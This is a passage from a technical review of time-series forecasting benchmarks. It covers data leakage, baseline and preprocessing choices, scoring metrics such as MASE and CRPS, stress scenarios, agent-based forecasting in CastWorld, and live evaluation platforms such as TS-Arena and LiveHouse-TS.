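|---|---|---|---|
| QuitoBench | Traffic to Alipay's applications | 1,290 test series with 5 channels each | Crossformer |
| Fidel-TS | Data feeds that require a login | 6 datasets | No consistent winner |
| TempusBench | Public sites such as Kaggle, and artificial series | 73 datasets, 53 models | TiRex, or Chronos-2 with covariates |
| BOOM | Datadog's monitoring of its own systems | 2,807 series, 350 million values | Toto |
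| Financial benchmark | American and international market and bank data | 9 groups of data, about 12 methods | None on returns; hybrid and machine-learning methods on spreads and bank data |

Xue and colleagues built **QuitoBench** by filtering about 500,000 records of application traffic and sorting the rest into eight kinds, based only on the training period. The average error was 3.64 times as high on the hardest kind as on the easiest, so the mix of kinds largely determines a benchmark's average error. Crossformer, with about a million parameters, had the best average rank (2.86 of 10 models), followed by Chronos-2 (3.36). Crossformer had an advantage over Chronos-2 because only Crossformer had trained on earlier Alipay data. Even after fine-tuning on the same data, TimesFM 2.5 had a higher error than Crossformer. Both results come from one company's traffic.

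**Fidel-TS** takes data from feeds that require a login, on the theory that they are less likely to be in training collections. It covers solar power in Calgary, Germany's renewable energy, weather in Jena, traffic speeds in New York, California's power grid and rooms at a university in San Diego. It also holds back some locations entirely, to test models on unseen places. Xu and colleagues found that no model was consistently best and that foundation models didn't show the robust zero-shot skill that their developers had reported.

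Requiring a login offers limited protection, though. The Jena data have the same 21 channels and 10-minute interval as the old Weather dataset and include 2020, the year that dataset covers, so part of Fidel-TS is probably a copy of one of the nine standard datasets. New York supplies about 90 percent of the 75 million data points, but that count ignores the number of channels. Counting every channel lowers New York's share to 63 percent.

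TempusBench looks for datasets that are absent from the known training collections of open models. Its 73 datasets come from only 37 cited sources plus artificial series. One file of Indian gold prices is the test for daily data, finance, dense data and continuous values. The "Electricity" task cites the paper behind the old Electricity dataset, but its data is the same size as a set of water-network readings elsewhere in the benchmark. TiRex won 72.6 percent of its comparisons on single series and 82.8 percent on multivariate ones, while Chronos-2 led on tasks with covariates with 79.3 percent.

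Its results for the model Sundial look suspicious. Sundial won only about 3 percent of its comparisons on single series, while seasonal naive won about 29 percent. Yet on TIME, Sundial's error was 24 percent lower than seasonal naive's. The most likely explanation is a faulty setup, which casts some doubt on the other rankings.

**BOOM** covers a field that general benchmarks mostly neglect. Its series have more flat stretches, sudden bursts and irregular behaviour than those in GIFT-Eval. On BOOM, Toto's MASE was 13 percent lower than that of the next best model, a version of Moirai. But Datadog built both Toto and BOOM, and 43 percent of Toto's training mixture came from Datadog's own monitoring. Cohen and colleagues trained on production systems and tested on a separate staging environment, where engineers try out software before release, so the test series aren't direct copies of the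 training series but still come from similar systems. *TelecomTS* (2025) adds that BOOM hides the names of its variables and normalizes their values, so a user can't tell what a series measures. The published median of 60 variates per series must also be wrong, because 32,887 variates in 2,807 series average about 12, and the average would be at least 30 if half of the series had 60 or more.

For the **financial benchmark**, Bejarano and colleagues clean each type of asset's data with the procedure from the standard academic paper, so differences in scores come from the forecasting methods. No family of methods could forecast asset returns to any useful degree. Hybrid and machine-learning methods did better on bank indicators and on basis spreads, which are gaps between prices that should be nearly equal, such as those of a Treasury bond and its futures contract. The returns would probably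 fail TIME's noise filter, but excluding them would have hidden the finding most useful to an investor. The benchmark tests only methods that use a series' own past, so it can't show whether economic news or other series would help.

Three foundation models appear in several of these benchmarks, which allows a rough check on whether the route matters:

| Test | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 | TiRex |
|---|---|---|---|
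| TIME, MASE ratio (lower is better) | 0.662 | 0.669 | 0.683 |
| QuitoBench, average rank (lower is better) | 3.36 | 4.21 | 4.36 |
| TempusBench, single series, win rate | 65.8% | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| TempusBench, multivariate, win rate | 77.7% | 79.2% | 82.8% |

TIME and QuitoBench rank the three in the same order despite having almost nothing in common, while TempusBench reverses that order. The agreement between TIME and QuitoBench deserves more weight because TempusBench has other problems, though the gaps on TIME are small.

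### A specification for a new benchmark

A team starting in early 2027 could work as follows:

1. Name the users and their decisions before collecting anything. Derive each horizon, the forecast dates and the steps to score from the decision.
2. Look for at least 20 independent sources, and let none supply more than a tenth of the total weight.
3. For each series, record the provider, the licence, the first and last observation, and whether the values are measured, simulated or calculated.
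4. Keep the raw files and publish the cleaning code. Fill gaps in the input only from earlier values, and don't score gaps in the test period.
5. Mark near-constant series, apparent noise and extreme values instead of deleting them. Report scores with and without them.
6. Compare series across datasets as well as within them, and treat those from one source as one group.
7. Have two people who know the field review the marked series before anyone runs a model, and publish their reasons.
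8. Require at least ten non-overlapping test windows per task, and a full year of test data where the seasons matter.
9. Count the series with each pattern, using fixed thresholds, and look for new sources where the counts are low.
10. Run seasonal naive and two established models. If an established model loses badly to seasonal naive, look for a bug before publishing.
11. Print a replacement date on the leaderboard.

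The eighth and eleventh steps conflict. If the test period is all of 2026, a model with training data up to June 2026 has already trained on half of it. The team can solve this by using two test periods. It would use the full year 2026 to test how models handle the seasons, and put a warning beside any model whose training data run into that year. It would rank new models on the most recent quarter, and replace that quarter every three months. At the end of 2027, it would replace the full year too and keep the 2026 data only for reproducing earlier results.

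*TempusBench* includes plans to refresh its test data regularly. *Impermanent* (2026) goes further and requires models to submit each forecast before the outcome exists.

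## Choosing baselines, input windows and scores

Even with clean data and well-chosen tasks, a fair comparison depends on which simple methods a new model has to beat, how much past data each model receives, and how the forecasts are scored. A careless choice of any of these can give an ordinary model a lead of 10 percent or more, larger than most gains that papers report.

### Which baselines to run

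No single baseline is strong on every kind of series. For each kind, the table lists a reasonable minimum and a mistake that would weaken the comparison.

| Kind of series | Baselines to run | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Strong daily or weekly cycle | Seasonal naive, and a linear model with a long input window | Setting the wrong cycle length, or limiting the linear model to 96 past values |
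| Wandering level without a cycle | Repeating the last value | Running only seasonal naive, which starts from an older value |
| Short yearly, quarterly or monthly records | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA, and Theta, which combines a trend line with smoothing | Leaving them out because they are old |
| Long records of many related series | A linear model and a small neural network, both trained on the data | Using default settings on unprepared data |
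| Mostly zeros | Forecasting zero, and forecasting the recent average | Running only seasonal naive, which repeats old sales on the wrong days |
| Known future inputs, such as promotions | A regression or boosted decision trees with the same inputs | Comparing only with models that don't receive the inputs |

*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared foundation models with seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) on 30 datasets. Each of these four classical methods beat the other three on 6 to 11 datasets, so a paper that runs only one will usually miss the strongest. On 16 datasets, the best foundation model beat all four, however much training data they had. On six others, including exchange rates, river flow and American economic indicators, a classical method won after training on at most 5 percent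 of the available data.

Even in this study, Jerome and Simon handicapped some baselines. To save computing time, they fitted exponential smoothing and ARIMA on at most the last 200 training values and allowed no cycle longer than 24 steps. A day of 15-minute data has 96 steps, so neither method could represent the daily cycle in the ETTm datasets.

Data preparation can matter more than the choice of method. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz, 2026) tested 11 models on 29,000 M4 series with 16 kinds of preparation. One was differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one and adds the forecast changes back up afterwards. The table shows the average MASE for some of the models, including a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network.

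| Model | Raw data | Scaled only | Differenced and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.34 |
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| MLP | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 |
| Informer | 106.75 | 5.51 | 2.25 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 3.04 |

Many of these series rise or fall over time, so a network trained on the early part has to forecast levels absent from its training data. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA allow for a changing level, and PatchTST rescales each input window itself. The MLP does neither, so its error is more than twice that of exponential smoothing when an evaluator only scales the data, as most benchmarks do. Differencing the data almost closes this gap but makes PatchTST less accurate, so any single way of preparing the data favors some models over others.

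Galindo Padilha and colleagues also picked the best of the 16 preparations for each model on each series, which moved the MLP from tenth place to first by average rank. But they picked by test error, so each score is the luckiest of 16 attempts, which favours models whose results vary most. An evaluator should use validation data to pick the preparation. The results apply mainly to short records, because 24,000 of the series are quarterly, with about 100 values on average.

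A small network is a strong baseline when researchers set it up well. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025; ICML 2026), Moretti, Marisca and colleagues gave an MLP calendar inputs and some parameters specific to each series. At a horizon of 96, with 336 past values as input, its MSE was within 1 percent of TimeMixer's on Electricity, Weather and Traffic. On Solar, with a shorter window, its MSE was lower than TimeMixer's. A separate linear regression for each channel had the lowest MSE of all the models on Weather. PatchTST still beat the MLP by 8 percent on Traffic, so the more complex design helped there.

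### How the input window changes the ranking

Benchmarks usually give every model the same window of 96 past values, which suits some models better than others. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, measured this effect on seven of the nine standard datasets, leaving out Exchange-Rate and ILI. They tuned the settings of six models, including an input window of 96 to 720 steps, separately for each dataset and horizon.

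Where possible, one study tested two versions of each model. A channel-independent version forecasts each channel from its own past, while a channel-dependent version also uses the other channels. The independent models did best with an input window of 96 steps in only 11 percent of cases, while the dependent models did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55 percent. A fixed window of 96 steps therefore favours models that combine channels. The choice of window can also change how those models rank against each other. On the Weather dataset, Crossformer clearly beat TimeMixer with 96 steps but lost to it with 336.

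After tuning, the channel-independent PatchTST had the best average rank of the ten model versions (2.14). The channel-independent version of a model beat the channel-dependent one in 21 of 28 comparisons, though three of the 28 are uninformative because one version ran out of memory on Traffic. The search was fairly small, with 20 trials to choose the window, learning rate, network size and several other settings, so another search might have picked different windows.

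### Most standard datasets can't test models that combine channels

Abdelmalak and colleagues suspected that combining channels didn't help because the channels contain little information about one another. To check, they used the Granger test, which fits two regressions to a channel. The first uses only the channel's own last $L$ values, and the second adds the last $L$ values of another channel. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums of squared errors of the two regressions and $N$ is the number of fitted values, the test statistic is

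$$F=\frac{(S_1-S_2)/L}{S_2/(N-2L-1)}$$

If the second channel is useless, $F$ averages about 1, because extra coefficients always fit some noise. With $L=96$, the average $F$ on the standard datasets was 1.40. The researchers used 1,000 time steps per dataset, which leaves about 900 fitted values. At that sample size, an $F$ of 1.40 means that leaving out the second channel raises the squared error by about 19 percent, compared with about 14 percent for a channel of pure noise.

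They repeated the test on six simulated systems, such as a double pendulum, in which every variable affects the others. $F$ averaged 88.5 on these systems, and the channel-dependent versions won 18 of 24 comparisons. DLinear, which was competitive on the standard data, came last on five of the six.

The simulations have much stronger links than most real data, so they don't show how often combining channels would help in practice. The Granger test covers only linear links between pairs of channels, and 1,000 steps of the Weather data cover just one week. But Moretti and colleagues found the same weakness another way, by replacing the part of iTransformer that combines channels with a plain network layer. The error barely changed on Electricity, Weather and Traffic, and fell by 7 percent on Solar.

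Researchers can't use such data to show that a new method for combining channels improves forecasts. A benchmark for these methods needs datasets where other channels, such as river gauges upstream of the one being forecast, measurably improve the forecast. Running the Granger test on the training part of each candidate dataset is a quick way to look for them.

### One configuration choice can reverse a ranking

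When one network forecasts hundreds of series, its designer can use the same parameters for all of them or give each series some of its own. Papers often treat this as a minor detail. Moretti and colleagues found that TimeMixer has series-specific parameters in its normalization step, which they could determine only from the code. iTransformer shares all its parameters. They ran four models both ways, with 96 past values and a horizon of 96, and got these MSEs:

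| Model | Electricity, shared | Electricity, series-specific | Weather, shared | Weather, series-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.151 | 0.136 | 0.177 | 0.153 |
| Crossformer | 0.146 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.154 |
| iTransformer | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| TimeMixer | 0.180 | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.164 |

On Electricity, Crossformer is best when all models share their parameters, and the plain transformer is best when none do. The most misleading comparison is the typical one, which uses each model's published form. In that comparison, TimeMixer beats iTransformer on Electricity (0.151 against 0.154) and Weather (0.164 against 0.170), but iTransformer wins on both datasets whenever the two models use the same configuration. TimeMixer's lead comes from its normalization parameters, but a reader of the usual results table would credit its architecture.

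Neither shared nor series-specific parameters are always better. On Traffic, all four models did at least slightly better with shared parameters, perhaps because its 862 sensors all measure the same thing. A model with series-specific parameters must be fitted to each series before forecasting that series, which gives it an advantage over a model designed for series it hasn't trained on.

Calendar inputs, such as the hour of the day, can also distort comparisons between models. The original iTransformer receives them, but the original PatchTST doesn't. On the Solar dataset, iTransformer's error is 0.197, which is 12 percent lower than PatchTST's 0.225. When PatchTST also receives calendar inputs, its error falls to 0.196.

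Moretti and colleagues want each paper to publish a "forecasting model card" that lists the input window, the shared parameters, the scaling and any extra inputs. Reviewers could then compare two models' cards to find possible explanations for a gap in their scores. Others argue that comparing complete systems is enough, since the M competitions advanced the field that way. Both views can be right, depending on the question. A company choosing a model needs to know only which complete, well-tuned system forecasts best, but a researcher who claims that a new kind of layer improves forecasts has to keep everything else the same.

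### How a flat forecast gets a good score

TimesFM 2.5's forecast for a sensor on a metro train's air-supply unit missed every spike but still had a MASE of 0.662. Qiao and colleagues attribute the forecast's smoothness to the model minimizing average error.

Suppose a reading is 0 except for one spike of 10 in every 20 steps, and the spike's position changes from cycle to cycle. A forecast of zero throughout has a total absolute error of 10 per cycle. A forecast that puts the spike one step late has an error of 20, because it misses the real spike and adds a false one. Seasonal naive nearly always puts the spike at the wrong step, so the zero forecast has a MASE of about 0.5 even though it never predicts a spike. A model that tries to place the spike will beat the zero forecast only if it picks the exact step more than half the time.

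A model's score also depends on how its predicted distribution is reduced to one number. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and when most values are zero, it is usually zero or close to it. *When, Not How Much* (2026) tested foundation models on series with rare events. On all datasets except one, the median forecasts were nearly flat in 14 to 65 percent of test windows. For models that return an average or a direct point forecast, the share was at most 3.9 percent. Evaluators should therefore score medians with absolute errors and averages with squared errors, and should not take a flat median as proof that the model learned nothing.

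### When to use CRPS, a decision score or a plot

CRPS suits a benchmark whose users will make many different decisions, because it scores the whole distribution. But it gives little credit for warnings of rare events. If a series is zero except for a 5 percent chance of a spike to 10 at each step, a forecast that puts all its probability on zero has an expected CRPS of 0.5. Correctly giving the spike a 5 percent chance only lowers this to 0.475. If the benchmark computes CRPS from the nine quantiles between 0.1 and 0.9, as fev-bench does, the two forecasts get the same score because all nine quantiles are zero in both.

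If the evaluator knows what decision the forecast will inform, the score should reflect it. Someone who must have enough servers 99 percent of the time needs a forecast of the 0.99 quantile of demand. The quantile loss at that level is 0.99 for the flat forecast and 0.19, or 81 percent lower, for the one that includes the warning. For traders, Qiao and colleagues suggest scoring whether the forecast gets the direction of a price change right. A score for spikes must penalize false alarms, or a model that always predicts a spike would score best. Scores that depend on rare events need long test periods, since only about one outcome in a hundred should exceed a 0.99 quantile.

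A plot shows why a score is good or bad, and Qiao and colleagues consider plots necessary for judging flat forecasts. But it's easy to pick flattering examples, so the evaluator should decide in advance which windows to plot, such as those with the median and worst errors for each task. Each plot should show both the whole series and the forecast window. For example, the Finnish traffic data in TIME look like dense spikes over the full record, but a closer view shows a regular cycle.

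MASE is unreliable on short histories. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) found that the MASE denominator varied by about 33 percent from one simulated series to another when each had 24 monthly values, compared with 9 percent when each had 200. Ratios between two models' scores on the same series were much less affected. SMAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of 67 percent and a forecast of 150 has an error of 40 percent.

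### Testing models on named stress scenarios

In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri caused record demand for heating in Texas while power plants froze and sensors failed. Models with low average errors on past data did badly. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, argue that benchmarks should also test models on constructed versions of such events. They make five criticisms of current tests, including those that add random noise to the input or delete random values:

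- They contain no events with a realistic onset, peak and decay.
- They don't test for broken relationships between variables, where each series looks normal by itself.
- They treat lasting changes in a system and missing data separately, although a crisis often brings both.
- They don't represent faults that spread from one part of a system to another.
- They report an average error without showing how much of it came from, say, the size of a shock or its duration.

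Their alternative changes a real stretch of data by an explicit rule with named settings. To simulate a heat wave, an evaluator might raise electricity demand by 10, 20 or 30 percent for three days and remove a tenth of the sensor readings. The benchmark would publish these settings with each test and report the error at each level of severity, so users could see where a model begins to fail.

One objection is that an artificial crisis is only "a researcher's caricature" and that benchmarks should use documented failures. Zhao and colleagues reply that a scenario is realistic if it preserves the structure of real failures, and that too few crises have been recorded for systematic tests. They point out that self-driving car developers routinely test on constructed scenarios.

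This reply works well for faults that affect only the input. If a sensor fails but demand stays the same, the recorded demand is still the correct answer. A heat wave also changes demand itself, so the designer has to decide how high demand rises and how quickly it returns to normal. A model then scores well by matching the designer's assumptions, which could be wrong. Evaluators could limit this problem by first checking that their rule reproduces a past event they did not use to design it.

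Zhao and colleagues also answer two other objections. They argue that larger training collections may not solve the problem, even if they include more past crises, because the next crisis may be unlike any earlier one. They propose keeping some combinations of settings secret in case developers tune their models to the published ones.

They also claim that scenarios protect against leakage, because a model trained on the original data has never seen the altered version. This is doubtful for sensor faults, because the correct answer is still the original series, and a model that has memorized it may look robust to the fault. The paper tests no models, so it is still unclear whether stress tests would change the rankings.

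### Tasks that supply more than past values

Human forecasters also read the news, check the calendar and remember similar situations. *CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a benchmark that supplies such material. It has 1,310 forecasting tasks from 25 datasets in eight fields, and each dataset comes with other measured variables (such as weather), dated events, facts from the research literature and earlier cases with their outcomes.

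The forecaster is an agent, a language model that can call software tools. It has 49 general tools, which retrieve material, analyse the series and run four foundation models, including TimesFM 2.5. It can save several forecasts, revise them over up to 30 rounds and submit one. In one task, an agent forecast a week of service requests to New York City from the previous 28 days. It checked the calendar and the weather, found that rain had little effect, and adjusted the forecast for the difference between weekdays and weekends. This cut the MASE by 9.6 percent from its first forecast. But the weekly pattern was already in the 28 past values, so the example is weak evidence that outside information helps.

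The experiments that removed information are more useful. On all three tasks that Pan and colleagues show, agents with the full set of variables and events had the lowest error. The variables helped more with physical systems, and the events helped more in retail. In some tasks, though, the agents receive the true future values of variables such as weather, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, so those tasks overstate how much the information would help in practice.

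Across all 25 datasets, the CastWorld agent had an average MASE of 0.828, compared with 0.896 for the next best system and 0.991 for Chronos. The agent could use several foundation models' forecasts, so its lead over Chronos doesn't come only from the extra information. The 23 competing methods don't include seasonal naive or exponential smoothing.

Unlike a task with only past values, CastWorld can test whether a forecaster looks for information when it needs it and whether it knows which of its own forecasts is best. Of the 15 language models tested, 12 sought more information after their first forecast in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra revised its numbers in 19 of 48 tasks, and in 4 of those 19 it submitted a revision that was worse than its first forecast. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 3 of the 9 tasks where it revised its numbers.

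The total score is harder to interpret. Accuracy counts for 60 percent, and the rest depends on how the agent worked, whether it followed the rules, and how much time and computation it used. On tasks where DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B had errors within 10 percent of each other, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 17 points higher out of 100 for its working process, mostly because it checked its forecasts more often. Since accuracy was about equal, this gap reflects the builders' view of good practice and doesn't show that checking helps. MASE is the better measure for a user who only needs accurate forecasts. Even MASE may overstate the language models' skill, because the tasks use past data and the models' training data may include information about the outcomes.

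## Scoring forecasts made before the outcome exists

All the safeguards so far are meant to show that a model has not seen data that already exist. A live benchmark avoids the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, submitted today, can't benefit from direct or indirect leakage. The idea is older than foundation models. The statistician A. P. Dawid argued in 1984 for judging forecasts in the order people make them, and the M6 forecasting competition, organised by Makridakis and colleagues, was a forerunner of today's live platforms.

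### How a round works

The best-documented platform is TS-Arena, which Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Arena*, present as an answer to the leakage problems that the same group had described earlier. It uses only energy data, such as electricity consumption, generation and prices, from grid operators and public data sites in Europe and North America. The platform sorts the series into 14 challenges, each with one sampling rate and one horizon, and starts one round of each challenge every day:

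1. A round opens at a published time. For the 15-minute consumption data from SMARD, the German regulator's data site, this is 8:00 UTC.
2. Participants download the latest 1,000 values of every series in the challenge.
3. They run their models and upload forecasts for the next day (15-minute data) or the next three days (hourly data).
4. Registration closes before the next value appears, at 8:14 in this example, and the platform rejects anything later. Hourly challenges allow 59 minutes.
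5. The real values arrive over the following days. Once the whole horizon is complete, the platform computes the MASE of each forecast and updates the ranking.

The platform also runs foundation models and simple baselines itself, under the same deadlines. Meyer and colleagues count 186 series, but their schedule lists 107 at 15-minute intervals and 107 at hourly intervals. Each source has the same number of series at both intervals, so many of the hourly series are probably averages of the 15-minute ones.

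Closing registration before the next value appears is not enough if the outcome is already public elsewhere. Two of TS-Arena's 14 challenges cover day-ahead electricity prices from SMARD. Their rounds open at 14:00 and 15:00 UTC, after the noon auctions that set the next day's prices. By then, prices are public for the entire one-day horizon and the first 31 or 32 hours of the three-day horizon. The hosted models receive only past values, so they cannot use these prices, but a participant could look them up. The platform's website now mentions only consumption and generation, so TS-Arena may have dropped the price challenges.

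### The 2025 results and their intervals

To fill the leaderboard at the start, Meyer and colleagues ran the protocol on past data for the whole of 2025, which gave more than 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million forecast values. In every round, they compared each pair of models by average MASE and updated a chess-style Elo rating. On the usual chess scale, a model that leads another by $d$ points should win this share of their rounds:

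$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The table shows the top five models, counting only the best size of each, and two baselines.

| Model | Rounds | Rating | 95% interval | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1289 | 1188–1371 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1270 | 1184–1343 | 0.682 |
| Moirai 2 | 1,150 | 1263 | 1167–1350 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1,902 | 1240 | 1138–1326 | 0.747 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 5,090 | 1214 | 1126–1308 | 0.723 |
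| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 810–1039 | 0.975 |
| Moving average | 5,089 | 609 | 535–705 | 1.431 |

Chronos-2 leads seasonal naive by 367 points, which corresponds to winning about 89 percent of rounds. It leads TiRex by 19 points, or about 53 percent of rounds. Foundation models clearly beat the simple methods on these data, but the ranking among the top models is uncertain.

The average errors are hard to compare because the models entered at different times. On hourly prices from SMARD, for example, Chronos-2 has a worse average MASE than TimesFM 2.0 (0.720 against 0.671) but a better rating (1328 against 1271). TimesFM 2.0 took part all year, while Chronos-2 took part only from October, when the series were probably harder to forecast. The ratings are less affected by this because they compare two models only on rounds that both entered.

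The 95 percent intervals on TS-Arena's original Elo ratings measure only how much each rating depends on the order of the rounds. An Elo rating changes after every round, so the final number depends partly on that order. Meyer and colleagues replayed the year 500 times with the rounds in random order and took the middle 95 percent of the final ratings. If one model beat another in 60 rounds out of 100, it beats it in the same 60 rounds in every replay, so the interval can't show whether it would have won as often in a windier autumn. The interval also doesn't shrink as a model runs in more rounds. It is 182 points wide for Chronos-Bolt, which ran in 5,090 rounds, and 183 points for Moirai 2, which ran in 1,150. Drawing whole weeks at random, with replacement, would come closer to what a user wants to know, since rounds in the same week share the same weather. TS-Arena has since replaced the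 ratings with the ratio of two models' errors, compared series by series, and shows the range of ranks that each model could hold.

A backtest also differs from a live test. Meyer and colleagues tried to approximate live conditions by letting each foundation model enter only from its release date, but their counts of rounds don't fit this rule. Chronos-2 came out on 17 October 2025, leaving 76 days and at most 1,064 rounds in the year, but the table lists 1,488. Moirai 2 could have had at most 700 rounds but is listed with 1,150. Most of the surplus is in the Finnish data, where the counts look as if every model had run in one of the two challenges all year. At least 28 percent of the rounds for Chronos-2 and 39 percent for Moirai 2 therefore seem to predate the models' release.

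The counts for the six SMARD challenges fit the rule. TiRex had the highest rating in three of them, Chronos-2 in two and the largest Chronos-Bolt in one, so foundation models still lead when only rounds that fit the rule are counted.

### Testing on data later than a model's release

Anyone can test a model using only data recorded after its release, without running a platform, as Meyer and colleagues intended for 2025. In November 2026, Nicolaysen did this for the carbon intensity of electricity (grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour), forecasting it 96 hours ahead for nine price zones in Norway and Sweden (*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, 2026).

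The study compares Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, a model that Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026, with two baselines that Nicolaysen had published earlier and left unchanged. The baselines are SARIMA, which is ARIMA with a seasonal cycle, and a set of boosted decision trees. One test covers 2025 and has 361 daily starting points, but Mistral doesn't disclose Timestral's training data, so leakage is possible. The other starts the day after Timestral's release and has only 14 starting points.

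Nicolaysen calculated beforehand how large a difference each test could reliably detect:

$$\mathrm{MDE}=\frac{t_{0.975,\,n-1}+t_{0.80,\,n-1}}{c}\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}}$$

MDE is the minimum detectable effect, and $n$ is the number of starting points. The two $t$ values set the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 percent. The variance of the gap between the two baselines' errors in 2025, $s^2$, was 7.65. The factor $c$ corrects for overlap, because four-day forecasts made on consecutive days share most of their hours. For $n=14$, $c$ is 0.75 and the MDE is $(2.16+0.87)/0.75\times0.74\approx2.99$ percentage points of error. For $n=361$, the MDE is 0.41 points. He decided in advance to call any difference below the MDE in the short test "not determined", whatever its p-value.

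The table shows by how many percentage points each foundation model's error was below each baseline's.

| Model | Baseline | Lead in 2025 | Lead after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, small | SARIMA | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| Timestral, small | Decision trees | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| Timestral, large | SARIMA | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Timestral, large | Decision trees | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Chronos-2 | SARIMA | 1.17 | 0.84 |
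| Chronos-2 | Decision trees | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The foundation models won every comparison in both tests, but every lead after release was below 2.99 points, so none of those leads is conclusive under the rule. The rule may be too strict, because the gap between the two baselines varied a lot and the foundation models' leads were steadier. Four of the six leads had p-values below 0.05. But the 14 forecasts overlap and cover only 17 days, which is enough for only four separate four-day periods.

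Leakage in the 2025 test would make the leads shrink on new data. All six leads did shrink as a share of the baseline's error. For example, the small Timestral's lead over SARIMA fell from 17 to 10 percent. But October 2026 was also harder to forecast, and Nicolaysen's own indicator of leakage, based on percentage points, stayed below the threshold he had set. The test is too short to show whether the leads shrank because of leakage or because the period was harder.

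This only partly reproduces a live test, because Nicolaysen made all the forecasts after the outcomes were known. A researcher who does this could try several designs and report the most flattering one. To guard against that, he fixed the design and analysis code first and recorded a digital fingerprint of them on the Bitcoin blockchain, which proves that they existed before the forecasts.

The data also differ from what a forecaster would have had at the time. They have no values for hours when hydroelectric plants were pumping water uphill, so Nicolaysen filled these gaps by interpolation or by copying neighbouring values. In the short test, he filled 54.5 percent of the hours in one Norwegian zone and 41.6 percent in another. A third zone stayed at exactly 24.0 grams, so nearly every method had an error of zero there. The foundation models' leads were slightly larger on the six zones without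 filled hours.

Chronos-2 had been public for a year, so a test of only Chronos-2 and the baselines could have used hundreds of starting points, but adding Timestral cut the test to two weeks. Nicolaysen has also started a live log. A daily job makes a forecast a few hours after midnight, stamps it in the same way and never fills in missed days. He has not yet analysed the results.

### Live forecasts of activity on GitHub

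*Impermanent* follows the 400 most-starred software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It counts new issues, proposed code changes, code uploads and new stars, and models forecast these counts by hour, day, week and month. Unlike electricity demand, these series have long quiet stretches and sudden bursts when a project makes a release or attracts attention.

In the first results, up to 12 February 2026, the four foundation models took the top four places. Their average ranks on MASE, among 11 methods, were close, from 2.94 for TiRex to 3.34 for Chronos-2. On CRPS, TimesFM 2.5 was far ahead with an average rank of 2.04, and Moirai 2 was second with 4.17. Seasonal naive beat all five statistical methods on MASE, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, but ranked last on CRPS.

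*Impermanent* also divides each score by the score of a forecast that is always zero. On MASE, the typical ratio was 0.61 for TimesFM and 1.27 for seasonal naive. On CRPS, it was 1.06 for TimesFM and more than 2 for every other method. Even the best model's distribution therefore scored worse than the zero forecast in at least half of the CRPS comparisons. Many of these series are zero most of the time, so a ranking without the zero forecast omits the strongest simple baseline.

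The evidence is also thin, because by mid-February the schedule allowed at most five starting dates for any sampling rate, and the hourly forecasts all began in the same week. Some of the forecasts also weren't live. The monthly ones start on 1 October 2025, before Chronos-2 or Moirai 2 had come out, so the team must have made the earliest of them afterwards. According to the appendix, the whole pipeline runs once a week, which would mean that most of the 24-hour forecasts are computed after the day they cover. This does little harm with a fixed model that receives only earlier data, but it makes those forecasts another case of testing on data later than a model's release.

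### The claim that live rankings reverse static ones

*LiveHouse-TS*, released in August 2026, is broader, with 17 public data feeds from 11 fields. It reports results on ten of them from 1 June to 1 July 2026, for eight foundation models and four classical methods. The static benchmarks GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME all rank Chronos-2 first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM 2.5. In the CRPS ranking on live data, Moirai 2 and Toto 1.0 rank highest, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 rank lowest among the foundation models. The paper concludes that static benchmarks miss a kind of robustness that only live testing reveals.

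This claim rests on little data. Each of the ten datasets follows a single thing, such as the price of Bitcoin, the flow of the Potomac River or daily views of the Wikipedia article on time series. Three cover conditions in Shanghai, and two of those are air temperature. If the claim were right, most published comparisons of foundation models would be a poor guide to practice.

The same models also did well on the same data when ranked by root mean squared error (RMSE). TimesFM 2.5 had the best average rank of the 12 methods (3.30), followed by Chronos-2 (3.80) and TiRex (4.00). Toto, second on CRPS, was last on RMSE with 10.70. A model's central forecasts and distributions can differ in quality, but this gap is too large to be believable. The table compares CRPS with the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average miss as a share of the actual value.

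| Series | Score | Chronos-2 | TiRex | TimesFM 2.5 | Moirai 2 | Toto 1.0 | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price | MAPE | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| | CRPS | 0.112 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.117 |
| Potomac flow | MAPE | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
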